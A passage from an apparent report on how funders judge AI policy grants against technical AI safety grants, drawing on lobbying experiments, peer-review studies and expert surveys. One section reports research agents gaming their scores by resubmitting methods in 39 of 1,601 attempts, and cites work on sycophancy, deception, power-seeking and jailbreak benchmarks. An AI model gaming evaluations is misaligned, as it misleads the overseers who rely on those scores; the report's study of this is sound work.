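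Adjusted for differences between the bills, the lobbyist's estimated effect was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about three. A large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible and can matter when a vote is close.

Legislators who got the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. But by chance the staffer had been given two bills that were popular anyway. When Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell from over ten points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be luck. They conclude that legislators trust a neutral source more than a lobbyist, which would be useful to funders, who could pay for neutral advice instead of lobbying. The case for this depends more on an earlier experiment,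 in which the same staffer did make legislators more likely to cosponsor bills.

In the other three experiments, each covering about 200 legislators, lobbyists for colleges sent emails asking for tweets in favour of education funding. In two, every legislator got the request, along with a research summary on one of two programmes, chosen at random. In the last, only about half the legislators got an email. No more than 3.4% of any group tweeted, and in the last experiment nobody did, with or without an email. These experiments mostly show that legislators ignore emails asking them to tweet. Camp and colleagues describe work by Grose and colleagues that did find an effect on tweets in another legislature, but only when the lobbyist took the legislator's aide out to dinner.

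All four experiments took place after the bills had been written. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may matter more when a bill is being drafted or when a committee chair decides whether to take it up, but their experiments couldn't test this. They also had to leave a handful of party leaders out of the second experiment because the lobbyist wouldn't risk having them assigned to the control group, so it couldn't measure his effect on the people he most needed to persuade.

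### Does the richer side win?

Researchers can't assign major laws at random, so some collect many political disputes and look at who won. The best-known study of this kind is *Lobbying and Policy Change*, in which the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed a sample of US federal issues. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, they found that neither lobbying spending nor donations from political action committees (groups that raise money for candidates) predicted which side would succeed. Similarly, Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (2015) that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes.

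Baumgartner and colleagues' result does not show that lobbying money is wasted, and they doubted that reading themselves. They suggested that spending on opposite sides may cancel out, or that rich groups often ally with poor ones, so that both sides of a dispute include some of each. If two industries always matched each other's lobbying budgets, for example, their spending would not predict who wins, yet either one might lose if it stopped spending.

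Groups also choose where to spend. A group that puts most of its money into the hardest fights will lose many of them, so the money will look useless even where it helped. Others mostly support politicians who already agree with them, which makes their money look powerful even where it changed nobody's mind. Kalla and Broockman say this is why decades of research on campaign money have settled so little. They cite a 2003 review in which over 75% of the empirical research was inconclusive or contradictory.

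Even defining success takes effort. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, examines a random sample of government agency rules, with each lobbying coalition coded by hand for whether it got the outcome it wanted. A funder could count its grantees' wins and losses the same way, but the count would not show whether the grantees caused the wins, because an agency might have made the same decision anyway.

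This matters for AI policy because both sides are spending money. A funder can't infer from a large opposing budget that a safety group was bound to lose. Nor can it use the research on many issues to reliably estimate the chance of winning from the size of a grant.

### The Nunn-Lugar Act

Funders who can't quantify a policy grant's impact sometimes cite a famous success, such as the Nunn-Lugar Act, Open Philanthropy's favourite precedent. If the Carnegie and MacArthur grant that funded Ash Carter's report was responsible for even a small part of the 7,616 warheads eliminated by 2013, it was among the best grants either foundation ever made.

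The records firmly establish that the foundations paid for the work, the report came out, Carter met the senators, and the act passed. Confirming events like these, or that a task force's author worked on a bill, doesn't require a control group.

What remains uncertain is how the senators would have got on without him, since by his own account they had already started on a similar scheme. He had every reason to play up his own part, so it is worth taking seriously when he shares the credit. His account leaves at least three possibilities:

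- The act would have failed without the report. The grant can then claim a large share of everything the programme did.
- The act would have passed later. The programme eliminated about 350 warheads a year on average, so a year's delay might have left roughly that many in place in 2013. The delay could have mattered more than that number suggests, because the danger of theft was probably greatest just after the Soviet Union broke up.
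- The act would have passed at the same time but in a worse form. The value of the grant then depends on which clauses Carter improved and whether they made a difference.

A funder's estimate of the grant's value could differ a hundredfold between these possibilities, even though almost everyone agrees on what happened. Interviews and old drafts of the bill might narrow the range, for instance by showing that a key clause came from the report, but they couldn't show how Congress would have voted without the report.

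The case is also weak evidence of how often such grants succeed, because Open Philanthropy chose it as a precedent after it had gone well. To estimate the success rate, a funder would need a list of all the task forces that foundations paid for in those years, including those whose reports nobody in the Senate read. Even a complete list would mix different circumstances, since the collapse of the Soviet Union was a unique event. The case shows that a modest policy grant can contribute to something enormous, but not that a funder could have picked this one in advance or would recognise the next one.

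### Where measurement stops

Researchers can measure the early steps of policy influence quite well because those steps happen many times, whereas a major law passes or fails once. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues studied 119,362 supporters of an anti-Brexit group to see whether mass emails get people to lobby their representatives (*Mobilising support when the stakes are high*). Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors, and Kalla and Broockman studied 191 congressional offices.

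An experiment on whole bills would have to be very large. Suppose again that a group raises a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, but that the researcher, like a real funder, doesn't know the 20% in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need to randomly assign about 290 bills for the group to work on and 290 similar bills for it to leave alone. No serious advocacy group would let chance decide whether it worked on the most important AI bill of the year, just as the college lobbyist wouldn't take that chance with party leaders.

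Funders could still test the early steps of policy influence more than most of them seem to. An organization that trains congressional staff could offer places by lottery when it has too many applicants, then test what those who did and didn't get a place know a year later. An organization that sends out briefings could stagger them at random and see who asks for a meeting. These tests wouldn't show whether an organization will change a major law, but one whose training teaches people nothing is unlikely to. The tests would be hardest to run for private advice to a few powerful people, which may be the most valuable kind of policy work.

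Funders also need to know whether a law helps once it passes. Hjort and colleagues already had most of the answer for the policy in their Brazilian experiment, because researchers had previously run controlled trials of reminder letters, two of them in Latin America. They could therefore count a mayor's decision to send property tax reminders as an improvement. Nobody has run a controlled trial of licensing AI developers, so even a funder who proved that its grantee got a licensing law passed would know much less about the law's benefits than Hjort and colleagues knew about the benefits of the letters.

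Neither technical researchers nor lobbyists can run trials on catastrophes. But technical researchers can test a method on a model a thousand times in an afternoon and leave some of the runs untouched for comparison. There are too few senators for lobbyists to test their methods this way.

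## Studies of how well technical research is judged

If technical grants are easier to evaluate than policy grants, experts who read the same technical work should usually agree about it. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have tested this twice by giving the same papers to two committees.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014, the conference's chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees review 166 papers independently. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (25.9%). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale as chairs in 2021 and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They copied a random tenth of the submissions and sent each copy to a separate set of reviewers, who didn't know about the experiment. The committees disagreed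 on 203 of the 882 papers in the analysis (23.0%).

Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because each committee rejected most papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The committees agreed less about which papers to accept. On average, each rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about 77% for random choices. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the organisers had run the review again.

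Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and if near misses count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls to 16.0%. The organisers later showed some committee members the other committee's reviews. In 48% of their answers, the members called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they sided with the other committee. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and attributed about half of the variation in recommendations to subjective opinion.

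The committees were especially bad at agreeing on the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for a funder like Longview, whose staff look for exceptional grants, not just sound ones.

Even so, a funder can learn a lot from noisy verdicts if there are enough of them. The chance that one committee accepted a paper was 49.4% if the other had accepted it and 14.9% if the other had rejected it. Suppose that a strong laboratory's papers all have the first chance of acceptance and a weak laboratory's all have the second. By the formula used earlier for bills, a committee's decision on one paper then provides about 0.33 nats of evidence, so a funder needs about seven papers to get 10 to 1 evidence that a laboratory is strong. The invented replication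 rates also gave a figure of about seven, while the briefings for Brazilian mayors needed about 99 decisions. The true number of papers is higher than seven because real laboratories produce a mixture of the two kinds. But a busy laboratory can submit a dozen papers in a year or two, which is more than the number of laws most policy groups can point to.

The funder learns from those papers whether reviewers like the laboratory's work, but not whether the work makes AI safer. The experiment also suggests that reviewers struggle to spot research that might do harm. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and one committee flagged 23 while the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags weren't random, but a funder couldn't rely on one committee to find the papers that worried the other.

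### Reviewers of research proposals

Unlike conference reviewers, who read finished papers, funders usually judge plans. Researchers who study grant review often measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and other circumstances. A common standard for good reliability is 0.75.

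Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, report that individual reviewers' scores are almost never close to one another. Earlier studies found correlations between reviewers' scores of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues also found low agreement among reviewers of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health.

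A funder can improve reliability by averaging several reviewers' scores. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviewers has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one reviewer's reliability is 0.26, as in the Austrian study, three reviewers together reach 0.51, and it takes nine to reach 0.75. From the earlier studies, Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that six to fifteen reviewers are needed. The senior staff who approve grants at Coefficient Giving aren't independent reviewers, because they start from the investigator's case. But Coefficient's staff spend much longer on each grant than a typical reviewer and can question the applicant, so their judgements may be more reliable than these figures suggest, though nobody has published the data needed to check this.

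Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability was moderate, between 0.50 and 0.65 depending on the funder. The stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement, and most of it was related to the particular application or had no identifiable source. Finding better reviewers would therefore help little. Reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

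Technical subjects don't have a clear advantage here. In the Austrian study, reviewers agreed more about proposals in the humanities than about those in the biosciences. This may be because the humanities proposals varied more in quality, which raises the correlation between reviewers' scores even if they are no better at judging the proposals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that scientists share clearer standards for judging a plan than people in softer fields do. None of these studies covered proposals to lobby a legislature, which could be harder to judge than either kind.

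*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European research programme, found high agreement among reviewers, usually three per proposal, even before they met to discuss their scores. The study suggests that this may be partly because the applicants were strong. But NeurIPS reviewers had the most trouble with the strongest papers, so the design of the process may matter too.

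### Whether good scores predict good research

Reviewers could agree with one another and still back the wrong projects. The best data for testing whether they choose well come from the NIH, which gives each grant application a percentile score. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better scores produced more publications and citations.

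*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored in the top 20%, and found that their scores poorly predicted which would be productive. *Research Funding*, an essay in favour of awarding some grants by lottery, describes reviewers' predictions within this range as barely better than chance. It also cites two earlier studies with similar results, one of more than 400 grant renewals and another of 1,492 grants.

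Both findings can be true if reviewers can tell a weak application from a strong one but not a strong one from a slightly stronger one. Li and Agha's correlation covers the whole range of funded grants, while Fang and colleagues looked only at the top, where most of the difficult decisions now fall because the NIH can't afford to fund much else. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap comes from where the cut-off lay, since two reviewers could give a poor application quite different scores and still both reject it.

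If AI safety is similar, a funder can trust expert reviewers to weed out bad technical proposals but should expect little from their ranking of the good ones. The NIH studies include only funded grants, so they can't show what rejected applicants would have done. They also measure only outputs, namely publications and citations, so a much-cited paper on a drug that never works would count as a success.

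Still, the NIH could find out that its scores were weak predictors of a grant's output because it had recorded them for thousands of grants and could count the papers that followed. A funder of policy work would have trouble running the same test, even with perfect records, because there is no accepted way to count what its grantees produce.

### Estimating what AI safety grants achieved

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to estimate the impact of nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made four years earlier. He chose friends and colleagues who knew something about AI safety and whose judgement he trusted. Two of the grants were clearly for policy work: $429,770 to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, and $400,000 to the Wilson Center for seminars on AI policy. The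 rest were mostly for technical research and training, the largest being $1,145,000 for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley.

The researchers first compared grants two at a time, and software turned the comparisons into a single scale. They then compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. They gave their answers as 90% ranges, such as "10 to 100 times as valuable". After seeing both sets of results, they made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and gave final estimates. Each researcher spent two to three hours on the whole exercise.

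The five researchers who used both methods on all nine grants often contradicted themselves. In 19 of the 45 resulting pairs, the two ranges didn't overlap, which would almost never happen if the researchers were well calibrated. They found the technical grants no easier. The ranges failed to overlap in four of ten pairs for the two policy grants and in 15 of 35 for the other seven. The worst results were for a $100,000 grant for machine learning security research at Stanford, about as conventional an academic project as any on the list, where four of the five researchers contradicted themselves.

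After the discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped, but some were so wide that overlap was likely anyway. On a scale where the grants' values added up to roughly 100, the ranges for one grant included 0.1 to 1,000, 48 to 90, and −16 to 54. Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy but acknowledged that social pressure could also have caused it. He had also given everyone a briefing that included some of his own opinions.

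One participant's notes show how a lack of visible output can count against a grant. He rated Open Philanthropy's fellowship for AI researchers 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as the Wilson Center's seminars, which he said had "no legible output". He thought it possible but unlikely that the seminars had influenced someone important. Yet he rated the Oxford grant, which paid for published policy research, at 20 to 50 times the value of the fellowship, so he was willing to put a policy grant first when he could read the results.

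For important decisions, Sempere recommends spelling out each step by which a grant is supposed to help. He tried this on the Oxford group. He multiplied together the chances that human-level AI would arrive before 2030, that it would be built in Britain, and that DeepMind would build it, then multiplied the result by the group's estimated effect on the odds of things going well. He got a reduction in existential risk of 0.081 percentage points, although his numbers multiply to 0.162. When he replaced them with ranges, the answer rose to 0.52. He defends the method because other people can see and challenge each number, as this correction illustrates. But the most important number, a five-point improvement in the odds, was a guess based largely on a senior member of the group having taken a job at DeepMind.

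Funders of technical work have relied on impressions too. One of the nine grants went to Ought, a research organisation. Open Philanthropy said its investigator would lean strongly towards renewing support if Ought made progress that "looks impressive to us and our technical advisors", and that other measures of success mattered less for the time being. An outsider could read Ought's research, but would have had to rely on the advisers' judgement of how impressive it was.

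### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Anyone can run the same benchmark and get much the same score, which seems to avoid this disagreement, but it is hard to know what the score means. *Safetywashing* compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general ability. It combined each model's results on a dozen tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics into one ability score, then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

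| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally when making decisions about them | 33.2% |
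| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A laboratory that reports progress on one of the first four benchmarks may therefore have only built a generally better model. The last two are more useful to a safety funder, because models didn't get better at them just by becoming more capable.

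A funder can't easily guess which benchmarks have this problem. Two standard measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, differed widely on the same models. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of only 20.1%. The analysis covered 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures will have changed. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important.

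An improvement in safety can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions, for example, is more truthful. But a safety grant that paid for this improvement achieved little if companies would have produced it anyway by making the model more capable. Policy grants have the same attribution problem, except that the other possible cause is other campaigners rather than the rest of the AI industry.

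In one case, *Safetywashing* goes further than its evidence allows. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. The paper concludes that much of this research is repackaged work on general ability, because researchers in the field use tests like QuALITY. But a researcher might use such a test to see whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers out of a stronger model. The relevant measure is then how much a supervision method helps, which a correlation across different models doesn't show.

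### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which is harmful if faster progress leaves less time to prepare. People prefer competent assistants, so training a model to give answers they like can make it both better behaved and more useful. Better supervision also improves both safety and capability, because developers can use it to train models on harder tasks.

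Even measuring a model can have this effect. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of what language models can do, the grantmaker responsible acknowledged that the results might reveal commercial uses, attract investment and help developers improve their models. She thought the benefits of a shared scientific understanding outweighed these risks. She may well be right, but this was a judgement about the whole industry, which reviewers could not have confirmed by checking the tests.

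When a group publishes its code, a funder can check the work, but every developer can also use the code. A funder could ask grantees to keep a risky method private. It would then have to evaluate the method much as it would a confidential briefing to a senator.

### An alignment result with a defined target

Technical research is easiest to evaluate when researchers agree in advance on what would count as success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. They scored each method on three to five benchmarks per fault, by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

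closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

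This avoids much of the safetywashing problem because it compares a model with its earlier version, not with a more capable model. The check on general ability tested only for losses, so it wouldn't have caught a method that raised the safety scores by making the model more capable. But each method was limited to about half an hour of training on a single chip and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, so there was little chance of making the model much more capable.

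For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better on almost every fault. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on. However, that comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

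A funder of this work would have advantages that a funder of lobbying lacks. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so a sceptic can rerun the work without trusting their account of it. An agent also learns within an hour or so that a method doesn't work and tries another, whereas a lobbyist may wait years to find out whether a bill passes and never learn why it failed.

Shared standards also help reviewers agree, mainly about mistakes. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the organisers rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had accepted them, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These were six of the 203 disagreements. Reviewers can usually settle whether a proof is wrong, but most of their disputes are about how much a paper matters.

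Even a carefully designed score needs some monitoring. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three in its group. In another test, Chen and colleagues made the agents look for more original methods. On the benchmarks, these methods did at least as well as the usual ones for both faults tested. In the simulated conversations, they did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy, a difference the benchmark scores did not show.

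The larger limitation is that researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues note that dangerous faults may first appear in more capable models, before anyone has built a benchmark for them. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Some of the most important alignment work has no agreed test of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if AI systems did this kind of research, it could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI noticed. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't. A funder of such research gets a paper that anyone can read, but may be no better able to tell whether its conclusions are right than it would be with a think tank's report.

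## Surveys of donors and experts

Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, reportedly found in 2026 that 13 of 22 large donors couldn't tell whether work on AI governance achieves anything. The donors were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies. AI governance is slightly broader than policy work, because it includes the norms and institutions that shape AI as well as laws and company rules.

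### What the donors' answers can show

The figures suggest that many donors are unsure about governance work. They don't show that it is harder to judge than technical research, because they don't include the same donors' answers about technical research. Perhaps just as many would have been unsure about that.

Even with both sets of answers, a sample of 22 donors could reveal only a large difference. The comparison would depend on donors who could judge only one kind of work, since those who could judge both or neither would add nothing to it. If the two kinds were equally hard to judge, each of those donors would have a 50% chance of finding governance harder. Even if none found technical research harder, at least six would have to find governance harder for the result to pass the usual 5% test (2 × 0.5⁶ is about 3%).

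The sample is also too small to show precisely how many donors are uncertain. Even if Future Matters had picked the 22 at random, the true share among such donors could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%. The result for AI company staff is weaker still. Four of the six donors at AI companies (67%) couldn't tell, compared with nine of the other 16 (56%). If one of those four had answered differently, the order would have reversed.

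Someone who trains models for a living has no special knowledge of legislatures, so even if people inside the AI companies can't judge governance work, others might be able to. A model trainer may well find an interpretability paper easier to judge than a policy campaign, while a former Senate aide might find the opposite. Neither has a professional grantmaker's access to confidential work.

Future Matters attributes the difficulty of evaluating policy grants to poor legibility. It notes that a policy group can damage its most important relationships by claiming credit in public, since an official who took its advice may not want that publicized in a fundraising appeal. Some donors may simply never have asked about results. The count of 13 doesn't separate donors who investigated and got no clear answer from donors who sent the money and heard nothing more. Agreeing on written targets before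 making a grant might help donors who never asked a good deal, but it might help those who investigated only a little.

### Donors without staff

Small donors have fewer ways to evaluate grants. *Ondrej Kubu's quick takes* describes a presentation that advised donors to compare at least ten options and hire someone to evaluate them, which is unrealistic for someone giving a tenth of a postdoc's salary. One slide listed what $1 million could do in different causes, such as save 200 lives with malaria nets or help 3 million farmed animals through advocacy. For AI and other existential risks, it listed only funding for three or four research projects.

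Kubu asked how to evaluate donations to AI governance. Savoie acknowledged in reply that he gave little to the field because such donations are hard to evaluate. Kubu still gives to it, but he has considered moving some of the money to other catastrophic risks where results are easier to see.

This is only one exchange, and it supports the broader claim that both kinds of AI grant seem hard to judge compared with malaria nets. "Three or four research projects" would be an equally uninformative description of a technical grant, so the exchange provides little evidence about how the two kinds compare with each other.

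A number on a slide does not always solve the problem either. The climate entry listed a reduction of 6.1 gigatons of carbon dioxide through food and farming reform. If $1 million bought that reduction, each dollar would prevent about 6,100 tonnes of emissions. The figure presumably describes what the reform could achieve if it happened, and leaves out how likely a donation is to bring it about. A policy group could produce an impressive figure for an AI law in the same way.

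Some donors would rather follow people with better judgement. GiveWiki combined the records of 220 donors' gifts to 88 projects, nearly all of which worked at least partly on AI safety. It was meant for people who lack the contacts and expertise to choose with confidence, and it ranked projects by how widely the donors with the strongest track records trusted them. The top three in one edition were FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center, which do technical research, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on policy.

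So donors with good records were about as willing to back a policy group as technical ones. They may have trusted its staff without knowing what it had achieved. Such a ranking also requires judging which donors chose well in the past. For policy grants, that means evaluating the earlier grants, which is the difficulty the ranking was meant to avoid.

### Asking experts about goals

Donors could defer to specialists if the specialists agreed, but in private conversations Muehlhauser had found little consensus about which goals were worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy commissioned a more systematic survey of specialists' views, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders and other organisations. Rethink Priorities' staff sent the questions to 229 people they had reason to believe knew about longtermist AI governance,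 according to the think tank's *Publications*.

In its survey, Rethink Priorities defined intermediate goals as more specific than an aim such as reducing the risk of a catastrophic AI accident, but less specific than a particular project. A licensing law would fit, while a grant to one group to draft the bill would be too narrow. Uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm matters more for intermediate goals than for broader aims, because hardly anyone in the field objects to reducing catastrophic accidents.

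The questions also covered when respondents expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People can disagree about a goal just because they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a law would take ten years to have any effect and would then be worth 100 units, provided transformative AI hadn't already arrived. An expert who sees a 20% chance that it will take longer than ten years to arrive would value the law at 20 units, and one who sees an 80% chance would value it at 80, even if they agree about the law itself. A funder who knew this could ask them about the dates instead of the law.

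Rethink Priorities hoped that funders, policymakers and people at AI companies would use the results to consider more options and to direct further research. These aims are sensibly modest. A poll can show a funder that a goal it takes for granted is a minority view, but it can't establish that the goal is good. Someone still has to work backwards from the final aim and show that the goal would help, and experts who have read the same few essays may share the same mistake.

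Readers have had to request access to a summary of the results and follow rules about sharing what they learn from it. The restriction is light, since Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request, but it is a small example of how caution about AI policy affects even research meant to help funders understand it.

The survey came out in the same year that Muehlhauser reversed his view of chip subsidies, and other experts may have changed their minds since.

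### Asking experts about company practices

Experts agreed far more when the questions concerned what AI companies should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements, and 51 did. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Among the statements, 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies trying to build it should:

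- assess the risks of a model before releasing it;
- test models for dangerous capabilities;
- let third parties audit their models;
- restrict how people may use the models;
- carry out red teaming, in which testers attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses.

With 51 respondents, 98% agreement means that about one person did not agree with each practice. The experts who replied may have been more supportive of safety measures than the 41 who didn't, but even if all 41 would have disagreed, 50 of the 92 (54%) would still have been in favour. A funder can therefore be fairly confident that most of the invited experts supported these five practices in 2023.

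The survey is itself a policy output from the Centre for the Governance of AI, an early Open Philanthropy grantee. Schuett and colleagues hoped their list would help people write standards and regulations. If a government later required all five practices, a funder would struggle to tell whether the survey had contributed, because nearly every expert the officials might have consulted already favoured those practices. When a survey finds a stronger consensus, it is more likely that the government would have received the same advice without it.

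### Why experts can agree on practices and not on goals

Muehlhauser's impression of deep disagreement is compatible with the 98% figures because the two concern different questions. An expert can think companies should let outsiders audit their models but oppose a law requiring it, because the law might create a market for lenient auditors or burden small companies more than large ones. Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do. Policy funders usually have to decide how to get companies to do it, and much of the uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm arises at that step.

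Respondents also didn't have to choose among the 50 statements. They could agree with all of them, but a funder with $1 million has to leave most good ideas unfunded.

Experts can also agree on the direction of a policy's effect but disagree about its size. Suppose one expert thinks audits would lower the risk from AI by 1 unit and another thinks they would lower it by 50. Both agree that companies should have audits, so a survey of this kind would record a consensus, although the second expert would pay fifty times as much for them. If the first expert expected chip subsidies to lower the risk by 2 units and the second expected them to raise it by 2, the two would appear to be opposed, although their estimates would be only 4 units apart, compared with 49 for audits.

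A survey like this one mostly helps a funder estimate the last factor in the formula for a grant's value, the balance between the chances of good and harm. The funder still has to estimate the other three factors.

This is still useful for comparing policy with technical grants, because a funder can hold the goal constant. With tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, a technical group might design a better test, and a policy group might persuade companies to run existing ones. Nearly all respondents supported the goal both groups are pursuing, so Open Philanthropy's greater trouble with sign uncertainty in governance should matter much less here. The technical grant still has the usual advantage of producing something other researchers can inspect, but the funder of either grant has to find out whether it led any company to change its practice.

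### When evaluators share a leaning

A funder who consults several experts also needs to know whether their opinions are independent. Some evidence comes from a reader who analyzed the data behind *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* to see which items tended to win support from the same people. Respondents who supported policy work also tended to support think tanks, and those who supported outreach tended to support technical work, though the details varied with the method of analysis. The reader excluded two items for which many early answers were missing, which were funding one person for a year and making a big company five percentage points more safety-minded.

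The reader found this pattern reassuring, because people guessing about policy projects wouldn't have produced it. Respondents seem to have had fairly stable views about policy work as a category, just as they did about technical work, though the reader noted that this didn't make their answers right.

For a funder, this has an awkward consequence. Six evaluators who all believe in policy work may rate a think tank highly for the same reason, and if that reason is wrong, averaging their scores won't correct it. The average of *k* evaluators whose errors have a correlation of *c* is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

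*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

If the judgements of six evaluators had a correlation of 0.5, a number invented for illustration, the panel would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent evaluators. Adding six more enthusiasts would raise that figure only to about 1.8, so the funder would learn more from adding one well-informed sceptic of policy work. The same is true of a panel of alignment researchers judging alignment research.

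## Funders' and applicants' accounts of vetting policy work

Some applicants believe that evaluators do share a leaning against policy work. Their fullest public argument with funders was in August 2022, over the Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund that is now closing. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Sam Hilton, posting as weeatquince (2022), complained that the fund invited policy applications but hardly ever approved them. Three of its managers replied, so readers can compare an applicant's account of the vetting with the evaluators' own, though both sides had a stake in the matter.

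### The dispute over the Long-Term Future Fund

Hilton called his evidence circumstantial. In the fund's public reports he found one grant for work to influence policy, which he had received himself in 2019 for a cross-party group on future generations in the British parliament. Staff told him of at least one more that they hadn't written up. He also knew of five applicants the fund had rejected, all of whom seemed competent to him. One worked at an established think tank, three were groups that wanted to start something similar, and the last planned a mass campaign.

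Several applicants had received feedback that Hilton found strange. Some heard that their project carried serious risks, which the fund couldn't specify. Others heard that someone the fund wouldn't name had vetoed them, or that their project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the managers stopped liking it. An applicant who doesn't know the objection can't correct it, even if it comes from a simple mistake.

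Hilton also described an hour-long interview in which he had to defend policy work in general. Oliver Habryka, the manager who had interviewed him, called this a strawman. He said he had asked how Hilton would overcome obstacles that people in policy often report, and that he asked alignment researchers similar questions because their field also had little progress to show. Hilton was surprised and added a correction to his post. But Habryka acknowledged that he questioned alignment researchers more hopefully, because he was more confident that some of their research would work and less worried that a bad project would do harm.

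Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, confirmed Hilton's main charge. She said the fund regularly supported policy research, but she set a much higher bar for projects that involve contact with policymakers. Its research grants included funding for the Centre for the Governance of AI and for doctoral students. She could recall only three grants in the previous year for projects involving policymakers, two of them new. She worried that such projects might push harmful policies, make an issue partisan, put officials off the whole field, or discourage better groups from approaching the same people.

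For this fund, the difficult cases were lobbying and private advice, while policy research faced a bar closer to the one for technical research. But a high bar doesn't prove that a grant is hard to evaluate. Bergal said she had rejected many AI policy projects partly because she thought the field had few good, concrete requests to make of policymakers. She might have judged quite easily that the work had little value.

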